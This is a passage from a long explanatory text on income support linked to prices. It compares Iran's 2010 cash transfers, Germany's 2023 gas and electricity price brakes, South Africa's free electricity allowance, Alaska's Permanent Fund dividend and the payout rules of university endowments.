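However, the bureau's independence rests partly on custom. In August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a weak jobs report and accused her without evidence of manipulating the figures. Her dismissal did not change how career staff calculate the price index under published rules, but in Argentina the falsification had begun with the removal of one official.

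## Two answers to dearer energy: Iran's cash and Germany's price brakes

When only energy prices rise, a benefit tied to a general price index rises very little, so some governments have designed separate payments. In 2010 Iran replaced cheap fuel with an equal monthly cash payment to each person, but inflation then wiped out most of its value. Germany's payments in 2023 rose and fell with each household's energy price, and households still saved the full price of every unit they didn't use. But the payments gave the most money to people who had used the most energy, and they gave suppliers a reason to charge more.

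### Cash in place of cheap fuel

For decades Iran sold its people energy far below world prices. *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* (Salehi-Isfahani, 2014) puts the cost at more than $70 billion a year, mostly income the state gave up by selling below the world price. The richest tenth of the population got about 2.5 times as much of this subsidy as the poorest tenth, because they used more energy. But the poorest depended on it more. Energy and bread made up more than 6 per cent of their spending, compared with 2 per cent for the richest.

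On 19 December 2010 the government raised these prices in one step. Rationed petrol went from 1,000 to 4,000 rials a litre, and petrol beyond the ration from 4,000 to 7,000. Bread doubled in price. Diesel rose ninefold, and would have risen 22-fold if truckers had not protested. In return, the state paid 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, for each member of a household. It had wanted to pay only the poor but found no reliable way to identify them. Officials deposited the first payments in people's bank accounts in advance and unlocked them the day prices rose, which helped convince a distrustful public that the money was real. The reform went through without serious unrest.

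The payment gave a family of four about 60 per cent of the minimum wage. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018), in *Cash transfers and labor supply*, put it at 28 per cent of the median household's income per person. It also far exceeded what most poor people lost directly. Adjusted for Iran's lower prices, it was worth about $1,080 a year ($90 a month). People in the poorest tenth had been spending less than $150 a year on the subsidised goods, so a tripling of those prices would have cost them less than an extra $300. That comparison leaves out bus fares and other prices that rose because energy became dearer.

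Household surveys track changes in poverty and inequality. Salehi-Isfahani defines poverty as living on less than $5 a day at Iranian prices. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone spends the same, to 1, where one person does all the spending.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in poverty | 10.2% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Gini coefficient of spending | 0.421 | 0.415 | 0.382 | 0.375 |

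Poverty had already fallen in the 2010 survey year, which ended in March 2011 and included only three months of payments, so the cash can't explain the whole decline, though it probably explains much of it. Between 2009 and 2012 the economy stagnated and the median person's real spending hardly changed, but spending rose by 30 per cent near the bottom of the distribution and fell by 7 per cent near the top. That is the pattern to expect from an equal payment to everyone rather than from a general recovery.

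Critics said the money would make poor people stop working. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei tested this by following the same households over time and comparing those that began receiving the payment at different dates. They explain in IGC's *Do cash transfers make poor work less* that tighter US sanctions in 2012 reduced demand for labour throughout Iran, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, jobs lost to sanctions would have looked like an effect of the cash. They found no evidence that the payments reduced working hours or the number of people in work, according to the summary quoted in Phenomenal World's *Compensation Treatment*, and found that women and self-employed men worked more. In a working-paper version, they report one exception, young people with weak ties to the labour market. They suggest that some service workers used the money to expand their businesses.

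An Iranian who earned more kept the whole payment, whereas relief under the Speenhamland scale shrank as a family's earnings rose.

### How the fixed sum lost its value

The sum was not linked to any price, and the government left it at 455,000 rials for years. By 2014 the general price level had risen by 120 per cent since the reform, so the sum bought only 45 per cent of what it had bought at the start. Applying rounded official inflation rates to that 45 per cent gives a rough idea of the later decline.

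| Year | Inflation | What 455,000 rials bought, compared with December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | 45% |
| 2015 | 12% | 40% |
| 2016 | 7% | 38% |
| 2017 | 8% | 35% |
| 2018 | 18% | 29% |
| 2019 | 40% | 21% |
| 2020 | 31% | 16% |
| 2021 | 43% | 11% |

The payment initially kept its value against petrol, whose higher price it was meant to offset. It bought 65 litres at the unrationed price in December 2010 and the same amount three years later, because parliament had frozen energy prices. In 2014 the government raised that price to 10,000 rials without increasing the payment, which then bought 45 litres. Before that increase, recipients lost purchasing power because everything else became more expensive, which a link to energy prices alone would not have prevented.

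The scheme contributed to the inflation that eroded the value of its payments. In the Iranian year that began in March 2012, the higher energy prices brought in 303 trillion rials, while the payments cost 413 trillion. The government printed money to cover the gap, which was about 1 per cent of the country's output. Malthus had warned about paying for a guarantee this way. Inflation in Iran had other causes too. The state printed nearly twice as much money for a housing programme as for the payments, sanctions halved oil exports, and the currency collapsed.

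Indexing only the payment would have widened the deficit. If parliament had tied both the payment and energy prices to the same index, revenue would have risen with the cost, and inflation would not have widened the deficit in real terms. Salehi-Isfahani's main lesson is that such payments must finance themselves and not draw on the general budget. Iran's payments depended on each year's energy sales, unlike dividends from a saved fund such as Alaska's.

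Later governments restored some of the lost value, usually when they wanted to remove another subsidy. In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices and added a separate payment for about 60 million people, but this time deadly protests broke out. In May 2022, when it stopped supplying cheap foreign currency for many food imports, it raised the monthly payment to 4 million rials for the poorest 30% of people and 3 million for most others. By then, matching the original payment's purchasing power would have required 5 to 6 million rials.

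In January 2026, after another cut in subsidised currency for importers, the government introduced a monthly credit of 10 million rials per person for buying basic goods. At the same rough inflation rates, the original payment would have needed to reach about 11 million rials by 2024 to keep its value. The credit also limits what recipients can buy, so it does little for someone who is short of money for rent.

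### Germany's formula

Germany had to act faster. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, household gas prices rose by more than 60 per cent in nine months. An expert commission proposed a one-off payment for December, followed by "price brakes" on gas and heat, and the government added a similar brake on electricity. The brakes took effect in March 2023, with back payments for January and February.

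Despite the name, they did not limit what suppliers could charge. Bundesregierung (2023), the federal government's report to parliament, gives the formula for a household's yearly relief:

relief = 80% × past yearly use × (contract price − reference price)

The reference price was 12 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for gas and 40 cents for electricity. Households whose contract price was below the reference price got no relief. The supplier subtracted one-twelfth of the relief from each monthly bill and claimed it back from the state.

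The average German single-family home uses 20,000 kWh of gas a year, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Understanding Germany's Gas Price Brake*. If a household had used that much and its contract price rose to 22 cents per kWh, its relief was 16,000 kWh × €0.10, or €1,600. Using less gas generally did not reduce this sum.

### Protecting a quantity without making the next unit cheap

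Many schemes that protect households from expensive energy lower the marginal price, which is the cost of using one more unit, but the German formula left it at 22 cents. The table compares what the household would pay under three kinds of help, excluding standing charges.

| Gas used this year | No help | Every unit at 12 cents | First 16,000 units at 12 cents | Germany's brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
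| 20,000 kWh | €4,400 | €2,400 | €2,800 | €2,800 |
| 16,000 kWh | €3,520 | €1,920 | €1,920 | €1,920 |
| 12,000 kWh | €2,640 | €1,440 | €1,440 | €1,040 |

The last two columns differ only in the bottom row. A household that cuts its use from 16,000 to 12,000 kWh saves €480 if every kWh costs 12 cents, but under the brake it saves €880, the full market value of the gas. It is as if the household owned the right to buy 16,000 kWh at 12 cents each and could sell whatever it didn't burn at 22 cents.

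This matters most when supply can't grow quickly and somebody has to use less. Suppose heating a spare room is worth 15 cents per kWh to a family. At a capped price of 12 cents, the family heats it, even though a bakery would pay 20 for the same gas. At 22 cents, the family turns the radiator off and is still €1,600 better off than it would be without help. In the grain example in the section on Speenhamland, the people with a guarantee kept buying their usual amount. If some had eaten less bread and kept the money, the price would have risen less.

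The design still puts some upward pressure on prices, though less than a scheme that makes each unit cheap. People with an extra €1,600 may spend some of it on heating, and because the state borrowed the money, taxpayers had no immediate reason to cut back.

### Did households save gas?

Braungardt, Hünecke and colleagues (2025), in *Ex-Post Evaluation der Energieverbrauchsminderung 2022-2023*, estimated what consumption would have been with the same weather but no crisis. Small customers, including households, used 9.6 per cent less gas than expected. Their savings peaked at 27 per cent in September 2022, before the commission had proposed the brake. Across households, industry and power stations, gas use fell by 23 per cent in the second half of 2022, according to Hertie School's *Energy crisis* (2023).

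The brake therefore can't have caused the largest savings. Use stayed below its expected level through 2023 and into early 2024, so households did not return to their old habits when they got relief. This is weak support for the design, because Braungardt and colleagues could not separate the brake's effect from the effects of high prices, fear of shortages and sympathy with Ukraine. Small customers had already cut back in March 2022, before their own prices had risen much.

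People also had to understand the formula for it to work as intended. *Lessons Learned from the German Double Whammy* (Hänsel, Kellner and colleagues, 2025) points out that the relief was hidden inside the energy bill and that officials often failed to explain it. Earlier research on electricity pricing suggests that many people respond to their average price and ignore the marginal one. A household that did this, used 20,000 kWh and paid €2,800 would have thought that gas cost 14 cents per kWh, and would have saved less gas than if it had responded to the marginal price of 22 cents. A separate bank transfer would have made the true price easier to see.

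### Who gained, and what it cost

The formula covered a larger share of the extra cost as prices rose, whereas a fixed payment covers a smaller share. Households paid about 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for gas in 2021. At 16 cents, the relief covered 34 per cent of the example household's extra cost. The share was 52 per cent at 22 cents and would have been 62 per cent at 30 cents. At 22 cents, the household still had to pay €2,800 for gas that used to cost €1,340, because the reference price was well above the old price and a fifth of its past use had no protection.

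Heavy past users got the most money. Hänsel and colleagues calculate that, at a price of 20 cents, the richest tenth of households received almost five times as much in total as the poorest tenth. The government's report, which assumed a price of 16 cents and compared only households that heat with gas, found a narrower gap, with a typical household in the top fifth getting €144 a quarter and one in the bottom fifth €96.

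However, past energy use reflects need as well as wealth, because some poor households live in badly insulated homes or are at home all day. Without help, the price rise from 7 to 20 cents would have taken between 1.4 and 20 per cent of total spending for most households in the poorest tenth. The brake reduced this to between 0.8 and 12 per cent. An equal payment like Iran's would have given more to the poor on average but less to a pensioner in a draughty house.

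Germany could have limited the relief going to the rich by taxing it as income, which would have cut the total cost by almost 20 per cent. According to MCC, a climate research institute in Berlin, suppliers could not cap the relief for very heavy users because a supplier doesn't know whether a meter with high consumption serves a private swimming pool or a block of flats full of poor families.

Germany ended the brakes after a year, so it never had to update the record of each household's past use. Under a permanent version, officials would eventually have to, because households move, have children and replace their boilers. If they updated it every year, saving 1 kWh now would reduce next year's relief by 8 cents (80 per cent of the 10-cent gap), cutting the reward for saving from 22 cents to 14. An equal allotment for each person would avoid this, but would remove the extra protection for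 people in draughty homes.

The cost to the state was hard to predict. The German federal government's *Auswertung der Preisbremsen und Abschöpfung auf dem Energiemarkt* (2024) compares the forecast made in December 2022 with spending in 2023, as recorded before the final settlement with suppliers.

| | Forecast | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | €28.7 billion | €9.6 billion |
| Heat | €2.2 billion | €4.1 billion |
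| Electricity | €43.1 billion | €12.5 billion |
| Total | €74.0 billion | €26.2 billion |

Energy prices had fallen faster than expected, but they could have risen, and the formula magnifies any change in price. If the household's price had risen 45 per cent, from 22 to 32 cents, its relief would have doubled to €3,200. Iran sold its own oil and gas, so higher energy prices could bring the state more income. Germany imports most of its gas. It did set up a levy on electricity producers' windfall profits, which follows Korinek and Stiglitz's idea of taxing those who gain from scarcity, but it paid for the relief through public debt.

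### Why suppliers could charge more

The relief depended on the price in each household's own contract, which weakened competition. Suppose a household using 20,000 kWh a year pays 22 cents per kWh and a rival supplier offers gas at 17. Without the brake, switching would save the household €1,000 a year. With it, the relief would fall from €1,600 to €800, so the household would gain only €200 and the state would save the other €800. A supplier that raised its price could expect the state to pay most of the increase.

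Some suppliers appear to have used this. Brunninger, Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Gas Price Brake Increases Gas Prices*, compared contracts on offer in Germany with those in Austria, which had a similar gas market but no such brake. They found that the brake raised total yearly gas costs in Germany, entirely because incumbent suppliers raised their prices, to as much as 90 per cent above what they would otherwise have charged. The comparison covers only contracts on offer, so it doesn't show how much of the €9.6 billion went into higher margins.

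The law banned abusive claims, but enforcement has been slow. BMWE's *Schriftliche Frage an die Bundesregierung im Monat November 2025* (2025), the economy ministry's December 2025 answer to a member of parliament, reports that the competition authority had opened 70 proceedings, 33 of them over gas. Two years after the brakes ended, the ministry could not yet say how many would prove abuse. The authority examined only what suppliers had claimed from the state and did not investigate harm to consumers.

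Basing the relief on the average market price would remove most of this incentive. If the average were 19 cents, the household would get €1,120 whichever supplier it chose, and would keep the full €1,000 it saved by switching. But someone stuck in an expensive contract would get less protection, which may be one reason to avoid using an average during a sudden crisis.

Germany delivered the relief through energy suppliers because it had no way to pay every household directly. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy crisis price cap for gas and electricity led to desired effect* (2023) reports that the association of municipal utilities complained that the work had consumed "enormous personnel and financial resources" and wanted the state to pay people itself next time. Tenants whose landlord held the gas contract also depended on the landlord to pass the relief on in the heating bill. Iran had made direct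 payment possible in 2010 by asking households to open bank accounts before it raised prices.

### South Africa's free electricity

South Africa chose a usage right. Since 2003, national policy has entitled poor households with a grid connection to 50 kWh of free electricity a month. The government considered this enough for lights, a small television, a radio, some ironing and boiling water in a kettle.

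A free allowance set in kWh doesn't need a price index. If the price of electricity hypothetically rose from 1 rand to 3 rand per kWh, the value of a 50 kWh monthly allowance would automatically rise from 50 rand to 150. The allowance also keeps most of the incentive to save electricity, because households that use more than 50 kWh pay the full price for each additional unit. Households that use less don't have this incentive, since they can't sell what they leave unused.

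The allowance lost value in another way, because national policy kept it at 50 kWh for two decades while households acquired refrigerators and other appliances. Some cities gave more. A family that uses 250 kWh a month gets only a fifth of its electricity free, so if the price triples from 1 rand to 3 rand per kWh, its bill still rises from 200 rand to 600. The German formula would have covered most of that family's past use. A guaranteed quantity therefore needs regular review too, based on what people need to run a home rather than on the price of electricity.

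Delivery has been an even bigger weakness. The national government funds the allowance through a general grant to municipalities, which can spend the money on other things. Far fewer households receive free electricity than the grant is meant to cover. Many municipalities require people to register as poor and to renew their registration. Households with prepaid meters usually have to claim their free units each month or lose them. Families renting backyard rooms often have no meter of their own, so they buy electricity from the landlord and get no allowance.

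## Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska saved part of its oil income, invested it, and since 1982 has paid residents an equal yearly dividend from the investment earnings. Iran, Germany and South Africa funded their energy schemes from current revenue or borrowing. For more than 30 years a formula set Alaska's dividend. Since 2016 politicians have set it in the yearly budget, usually at half the formula's amount or less. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, but it bought less than a third as much.

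### From oil wells to residents

Companies that drill on state land pay Alaska a royalty, a share of the oil's value. In 1976, with large oil revenues expected, Governor Jay Hammond proposed saving some of the money for later generations and keeping it away from wasteful politicians. This required a constitutional amendment because Alaska's constitution bans lawmakers from committing a source of revenue to one purpose in advance. The amendment, quoted in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), puts at least 25 per cent of mineral royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest this principal but can't spend it without amending the constitution again.

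The fund's earnings go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority with the governor's agreement. Dividends come out of this reserve. Oil revenue built the fund, but its yearly earnings come from shares, bonds and buildings around the world.

The legislature at first wanted to reward long residence. According to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Historical Timeline*, a 1980 law promised each adult $50 for every year lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck down this formula in 1982 as unequal treatment, and the legislature switched to equal payments.

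Residents must now live in Alaska for a full calendar year before they qualify, and must apply every year. About a quarter of applicants are children. Creditors can take up to 80 per cent of a dividend, and government agencies can take all of it. In 2019 they took $44 million, about 4 per cent of the total, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Permanent Fund Dividend Division Annual Report 2019* (2019).

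### How the formula worked

The formula starts with the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years, which end in June. Net income includes interest, rents and profits on assets the fund has sold, but not gains on assets it still holds. Officials take 21 per cent of the five-year total, slightly more than an average year's income, and set aside half of that for dividends. They divide this money by the number of people they expect to qualify.

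The Alaska Legislature's *SJR 1*, a file on a proposed constitutional amendment, includes the calculation for 2014.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Net income for 2010 to 2014 (1,590 + 2,143 + 1,568 + 2,928 + 3,531) | $11,760 million |
| 21 per cent of the total | $2,469.6 million |
| Half of that | $1,234.8 million |
| After adding last year's balance and deducting running costs and other state spending | $1,208.6 million |
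| Divided among about 641,500 people | $1,884 each |

A year earlier the dividend had been only $900. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2021), the state body that manages the fund, the 2013 dividend drew $604 million, which implies a five-year total of about $5.75 billion. The fund must therefore have lost about $2.5 billion in 2009, during the financial crisis. That loss held dividends down until 2014, when it dropped out of the five-year total and the payment more than doubled. Averaging spread the loss over several years, but it also meant that a dividend's size had little to do with what recipients needed that year.

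### The veto and the court

By 2015 oil had become cheap and the state had a deficit of $3.5 billion. A simple majority of legislators could have used the fund's earnings to help cover the deficit, but the Juneau Empire's *Most Alaskans to get nearly $2,072 each in oil money* warned that proposing this could be "the political kiss of death".

In 2016 the legislature voted $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but they did not vote on an override when they met in July. Each recipient got $1,022.

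State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the transfer was automatic and the governor could not veto it.

The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the amendment lifted the ban on committing revenue in advance only for money going into the fund, not for earnings coming out. The judges found almost no sign that legislators in 1976 had discussed such a large change to the state's budget system, or that anyone had told voters about it. They also noted that the legislature had voted to approve the dividend money every year since 1982, apparently because it feared breaking the ban.

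After the ruling, the formula was still law but could not authorize payments by itself. Alaskans receive a dividend only if the legislature votes for one and the governor does not veto it, whereas Social Security's yearly increase takes effect unless Congress stops it.

Legislators soon ignored the formula themselves. In 2017 they approved a dividend of $1,100 per person, when the formula would have paid about $2,300. Alaska Dispatch News (2017) reported that this cut the total cost from roughly $1.5 billion to $670 million and left the difference in the reserve, where lawmakers could use it for the budget.

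### One pot for dividends and public services

A 2018 law made the fund a regular source of money for the state government. Under the Alaska Legislature's *Conference CS for Senate Bill No. 26* (2018), the state could draw 5.25 per cent of the fund's average value over five years, excluding the most recent year. The rate fell to 5 per cent in July 2021. For the fiscal year that began that month, the average value was $61.4 billion, so the draw was $3.07 billion.

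The law didn't say how much of the draw should go to dividends. *Legislature passes Permanent Fund bill* (Bailey, 2018) pointed out that it left the dividend formula unchanged, although the two rules worked poorly together. In the example year, the formula would have taken $2.51 billion, or 82 per cent of the draw, leaving about $560 million for public services. Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed a dividend of $2,350, but the legislature settled on about $1,100, which used 23 per cent of the draw.

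The draw from the Permanent Fund supplies more than 55 per cent of the money the state can spend freely, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so paying a larger dividend means cutting schools and other services, using savings, or introducing a new tax. Fortune (2025) reports that most lawmakers now consider the dividend formula unaffordable, and the dividend is often one of the last things they settle in the budget.

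| Year | What the formula would have paid (approximate) | What residents got |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,050 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | $2,300 | $1,100 |
| 2021 | $3,900 | $1,114 |
| 2024 | $3,500 | $1,702 |
| 2026 | $3,800 | $1,200 |

The figures for 2016 and 2021 come from dividing the formula's total, minus typical deductions, by the number of recipients. The last two payments include energy relief. The table somewhat overstates what Alaskans have lost, because paying the full amounts since 2016 without new taxes would have drawn more from the fund and reduced its later earnings.

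Cutting everyone's dividend by the same amount works like a flat tax on every resident. In 2026 the cut was about $2,600 a person, or $10,400 for a family of four. That is 20 per cent of a $52,000 income but 2 per cent of a $520,000 income. Keithley (2026) therefore argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* that paying for government with dividend money hurts lower- and middle-income families most. An income tax could raise the same sum with less harm to them. Cutting school funding to pay bigger dividends might not help them, since they also rely on public services.

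### The 2026 dividend and the reserve

The 2026 dividend was a compromise between the House and Senate. In April the House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a dividend of $1,500 a person. In May the Senate approved $1,000 plus a $150 energy rebate (Brooks, 2026). Negotiators agreed on $1,000 plus a $200 rebate, and the state began paying nearly 600,000 people on 1 October.

The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) put the fund's value at $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, after a 12.4 per cent return over the year. But most of that was principal and unrealised gains on it, which the state cannot legally spend. The earnings reserve held $4.0 billion already committed to the next draw and another $10.6 billion of realised earnings. Without new earnings, the $10.6 billion would cover fewer than three more draws.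 A long run of bad years could therefore leave the state with tens of billions of dollars in the fund and no legal way to pay a dividend.

In 2023 the reserve had only $4.8 billion uncommitted, and The Alaska Current (2023) reported on modelling in which it ran out by the summer of 2027 under mid-range assumptions. Strong investment returns have since made that very unlikely. The legislature also kept an estimated $1.5 billion in the reserve in 2026 by skipping a transfer meant to protect the principal from inflation.

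### What the dividend buys

State law provides for a yearly transfer from the fund's reserve to its principal to offset inflation. In fiscal year 2015, the transfer was $624 million. The dividend never had this protection, so it kept up with prices only when the fund's earnings grew fast enough.

The payment figures below come mostly from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The last column uses national consumer prices, but prices in Alaska may have risen at a different rate.

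| Year | Payment | Value in 1982 dollars (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1984 | $331 | $310 |
| 2000 | $1,964 | $1,100 |
| 2013 | $900 | $370 |
| 2015 | $2,072 | $840 |
| 2022, with energy relief | $3,284 | $1,080 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $300 |
| 2026, with energy relief | $1,200 | $350 |

The 2015 dividend was the largest to that point in nominal dollars, but it bought less than the first dividend had. The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

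To keep the value of the first dividend, Alaska would have had to pay about $3,300 a person in 2025. With 600,000 recipients, that would have cost $2 billion, more than half of that year's $3.8 billion draw from the fund. The fund could have paid it, but the state would have needed other money for public services.

Alaska's constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal but does not protect it from inflation. The yearly transfer to offset inflation needs a vote of the legislature, which made no transfer for 2016, 2017 or 2018. It also made none for 2021 or 2022, although it had paid in an extra $4 billion in advance in 2020.

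### When dear oil raises the dividend

Alaska's dividend was a poor hedge against energy prices because its formula passed on almost none of the extra revenue the state earns when oil prices rise. Suppose high oil prices bring the fund an extra $500 million in royalties, on which it earns 6 per cent a year, or $30 million. Dividends get 10.5 per cent of that in the first year, about $5 a person. After five years the increase reaches $25. In 2012 and 2013, oil cost around $100 a barrel, but dividends were below $1,000 because of the investment losses of 2009.

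The hedge worked in 2022 because the legislature chose to pass the money on. Oil prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, and legislators approved a dividend of $2,622 plus $662 for energy relief. The dividend alone took about half of that year's draw from the Permanent Fund, up from less than a quarter in 2021, although the draw grew by only 9 per cent. Oil revenue probably made the larger share possible by paying for more of the government's own costs.

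If the price of heating fuel rises by $2 a gallon, a household that burns 800 gallons a year pays $1,600 more. The energy relief alone would have given a family of four $2,648, more than enough to cover the increase, but someone living alone in a similar house would have received only $662. Equal payments per person favour large households, while Germany's price brakes favoured households that had used a lot of energy.

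Oil prices rose again in 2026, this time because of the war between the United States and Iran. Oil reached about $116 a barrel in May, compared with the state's forecast of $62, and Smith (2026), in *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, reported a revenue surplus of nearly $600 million. The $200 relief payment passed on about a fifth of the surplus. It would have covered half of the extra heating cost for the family of four and an eighth for the person living alone. Prices rose just as rural school districts were buying fuel in advance, according to *Governor Dunleavy Signs FY 2027 Budget with Expanded Support for School Infrastructure* (Office of the Alaska Governor, 2026). Households that stocked up at the same time would have waited months for the payment, which arrived in October.

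So the dividend protected people from high fuel prices only when the state's income rose with those prices and politicians decided to share it. If rents rose instead, the state would have no comparable windfall. In 2015 the fund did hold a fifth of American Homes 4 Rent, which rents out family houses across the United States, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2015 Annual Report* (2015). But that stake was worth $718 million, or 1.4 per cent of the fund, far too little to offset a tenant's higher rent.

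### Poverty and jobs

The economist Scott Goldsmith, whose 2010 study the *SJR 1* file quotes, credits the dividend with helping to reduce poverty, especially among Alaska Natives and in villages with few paid jobs. Between the early 1980s and the early 2000s, incomes grew by 25 per cent among the poorest fifth of Alaskans and by 10 per cent among the richest fifth. Alaska was the only state where incomes grew faster at the bottom than at the top. This is consistent with an equal payment, which raises low incomes by a larger percentage, but the comparison can't separate the dividend's effect from that of other changes in the state's economy.

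Goldsmith also roughly estimated that spending from dividends supported 10,000 jobs. A later estimate in the same file suggests that taking $1 billion out of dividends could eliminate about 7,000 jobs, fewer than would be lost if the state saved the same amount by laying off its own workers. Both figures describe the effect of people spending the money, not whether recipients choose to work less, which the Iranian household surveys did test.

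### Did voters protect the dividend?

Alaska's experience weakens a common argument for universal payments, which is that they are politically safe because everyone will defend them. Until 2015 the state looked like good evidence for this argument. Then a governor halved the dividend, the legislature did much the same the next year, and lawmakers have paid less than the formula provides ever since.

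Voters still care about the dividend. Persily (2026), in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, complains that candidates promise big dividends every election year. Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 in 2025, and the legislature approved $1,000. Candidates lose nothing by promising a large dividend, but legislators have to balance a budget. The people who want a larger dividend also want schools and no income tax, and some may well prefer the smaller payment once they consider the alternatives.

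Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, through several budget crises, and the fund still has its principal. The dividend's popularity seems to have kept the payments going but done much less to protect their size.

Wielechowski's proposed amendment, SJR 1, would have written the dividend formula into the constitution, but it never took effect. It would have protected recipients from vetoes and left the state much less room to respond to a fall in oil revenue. In 2021, lawmakers would have had to find another $1.8 billion through taxes, spending cuts or savings.

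## Payout rules of university endowments and Norway's fund

A fund can lose a third of its value in a year, but the people who live on it still have the same bills. The payout rule, the formula that sets how much the fund may spend each year, determines how much of the loss reaches them. American universities have used such rules for decades, and Norway applies one to more than a trillion dollars of oil money. A rule can spread a loss over many years, but the fund shrinks if the rule spreads the loss too slowly or sets spending equal to the full average return. Managers also don't always follow their own rules.

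### Tobin's definition

An endowment is money, much of it from donors, that a university invests to support itself indefinitely. In *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?*, Tobin (1974) proposed that a university should limit its spending from the endowment to an amount that lets the existing funds support the same activities forever. He argued that trustees should act as if the university were immortal, give future students the same weight as today's, and not use expected gifts to justify spending more now.

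Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010) infer from this, in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, that payments should be steady after inflation and that a market gain or loss should change them only by the yearly income it adds or removes. If a university makes an unexpected $10 million and expects to earn 4 per cent on it, it should spend an extra $400,000 a year. After an equal loss, it should cut spending by the same amount.

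Nobody knows what a fund will earn, so institutions use simpler formulas that correct for bad guesses by adjusting payments as the fund's value changes.

### Three rules after a market fall

Suppose a fund holds $600,000 for each recipient and pays out 4 per cent a year. Each recipient gets $24,000 a year, or $2,000 a month, which is what the tenant in the first section lives on. In the formulas below, P is last year's payment, V is the fund's current value and i is the inflation rate.

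| Rule | This year's payment |
|---|---|
| Fixed sum raised with inflation | P × (1 + i) |
| Fixed percentage | 0.04 × V |
| Mixture | 0.8 × P × (1 + i) + 0.2 × 0.04 × V |

Yale, where Tobin taught, uses a mixture of this kind. Mork, Harang and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic spending and portfolio decisions with a soft social norm*, call it the MIT-Tobin rule.

Now suppose a market fall shrinks the fund by 30 per cent, to $420,000, while prices rise 6 per cent. The tenant then needs $2,120 a month to buy what she bought before. After that, prices stay the same and the fund earns 5 per cent a year.

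| Rule | First monthly payment after the fall | Yearly payment as a share of the fund | Monthly payment four years later | Fund four years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum raised with inflation | $2,120 | 6.1% | $2,120 | $395,000 |
| Fixed percentage | $1,400 | 4.0% | $1,445 | $434,000 |
| Mixture | $1,976 | 5.6% | $1,622 | $411,000 |

The fixed sum protects the tenant completely, but the fund runs out after 31 years, even with no more bad years. The fixed percentage can't empty the fund, because it always leaves 96 per cent of the balance. But it immediately cuts what she can buy by a third, and her payment takes about 52 years to get back to $2,120.

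The mixture delays most of the cut. She can buy only 7 per cent less in the first year, but four years later she can buy 23 per cent less than before the fall, and the fund is smaller than it would have been under the fixed percentage. The delay gives her time to adjust, which is valuable to someone who has signed a lease.

Most universities smooth their payments by averaging, as Alaska does with its percentage draw. Brown and colleagues give the example of paying 5 per cent of an endowment's average value over three years. Under this rule, a loss this year lowers only later payments.

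### Why the average return is too much to spend

A fund that earns an average of 5 per cent a year after inflation can spend 5 per cent a year and keep its value only if it earns exactly 5 per cent every year. Suppose instead that it gains 20 per cent in half of all years and loses 10 per cent in the other half. The average is still 5 per cent, but over one good and one bad year the fund grows by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08. That is only 3.9 per cent a year, because the 10 per cent loss applies to a fund that the good year has made larger.

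The general formula is approximately

long-run growth = average return − (volatility² ÷ 2) − spending rate

Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, a measure of how far they typically differ from their average. Its square is the variance. At 15 per cent volatility, half the variance is 0.15² ÷ 2, or about 1.1 per cent. Subtracting this from the average real return of 5 per cent again leaves 3.9 per cent as the most the fund can spend without shrinking in the long run. The finance researchers Philip Dybvig and Zhenjiang Qin set this limit for any fund meant to last forever. To support a 5 per cent draw like Alaska's at the same volatility, a fund would need an average real return of about 6.1 per cent.

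If the fund spends the full 5 per cent, its typical value falls by about 1.1 per cent a year, to a third of the starting value after a century. Its average value over all possible futures does not fall, because a few extremely lucky outcomes make up for many poor ones. But a recipient lives through only one of those futures, so the average is of little use to them. Dybvig (1998) points out in *Using Asset Allocation to Protect Spending* that betting a whole endowment on a horse race at fair odds would also preserve it on average.

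*The Optimal Spending Rate versus the Expected Real Return* (2021) proves that a fund which spends its expected return is certain to shrink towards nothing eventually. It also estimates, from historical returns on US shares, that a fund spending its full expected return of 6.5 per cent has a 36 per cent chance of falling to a tenth of its value before it grows by half. If the fund spends 2.6 per cent, the chance is 0.5 per cent. At the higher spending rate, the fall takes 85 years on average, so the politicians who set the rate would rarely see the result.

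The average return is also a guess. Dybvig warns against relying on past US returns, because investors study the US market partly for its unusual success. He cites a comparison in which US share prices rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, while the average across all the countries studied was 0.8 per cent. An error of a percentage point or two in the expected return matters at least as much as the correction for volatility.

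### When smoothing empties a fund

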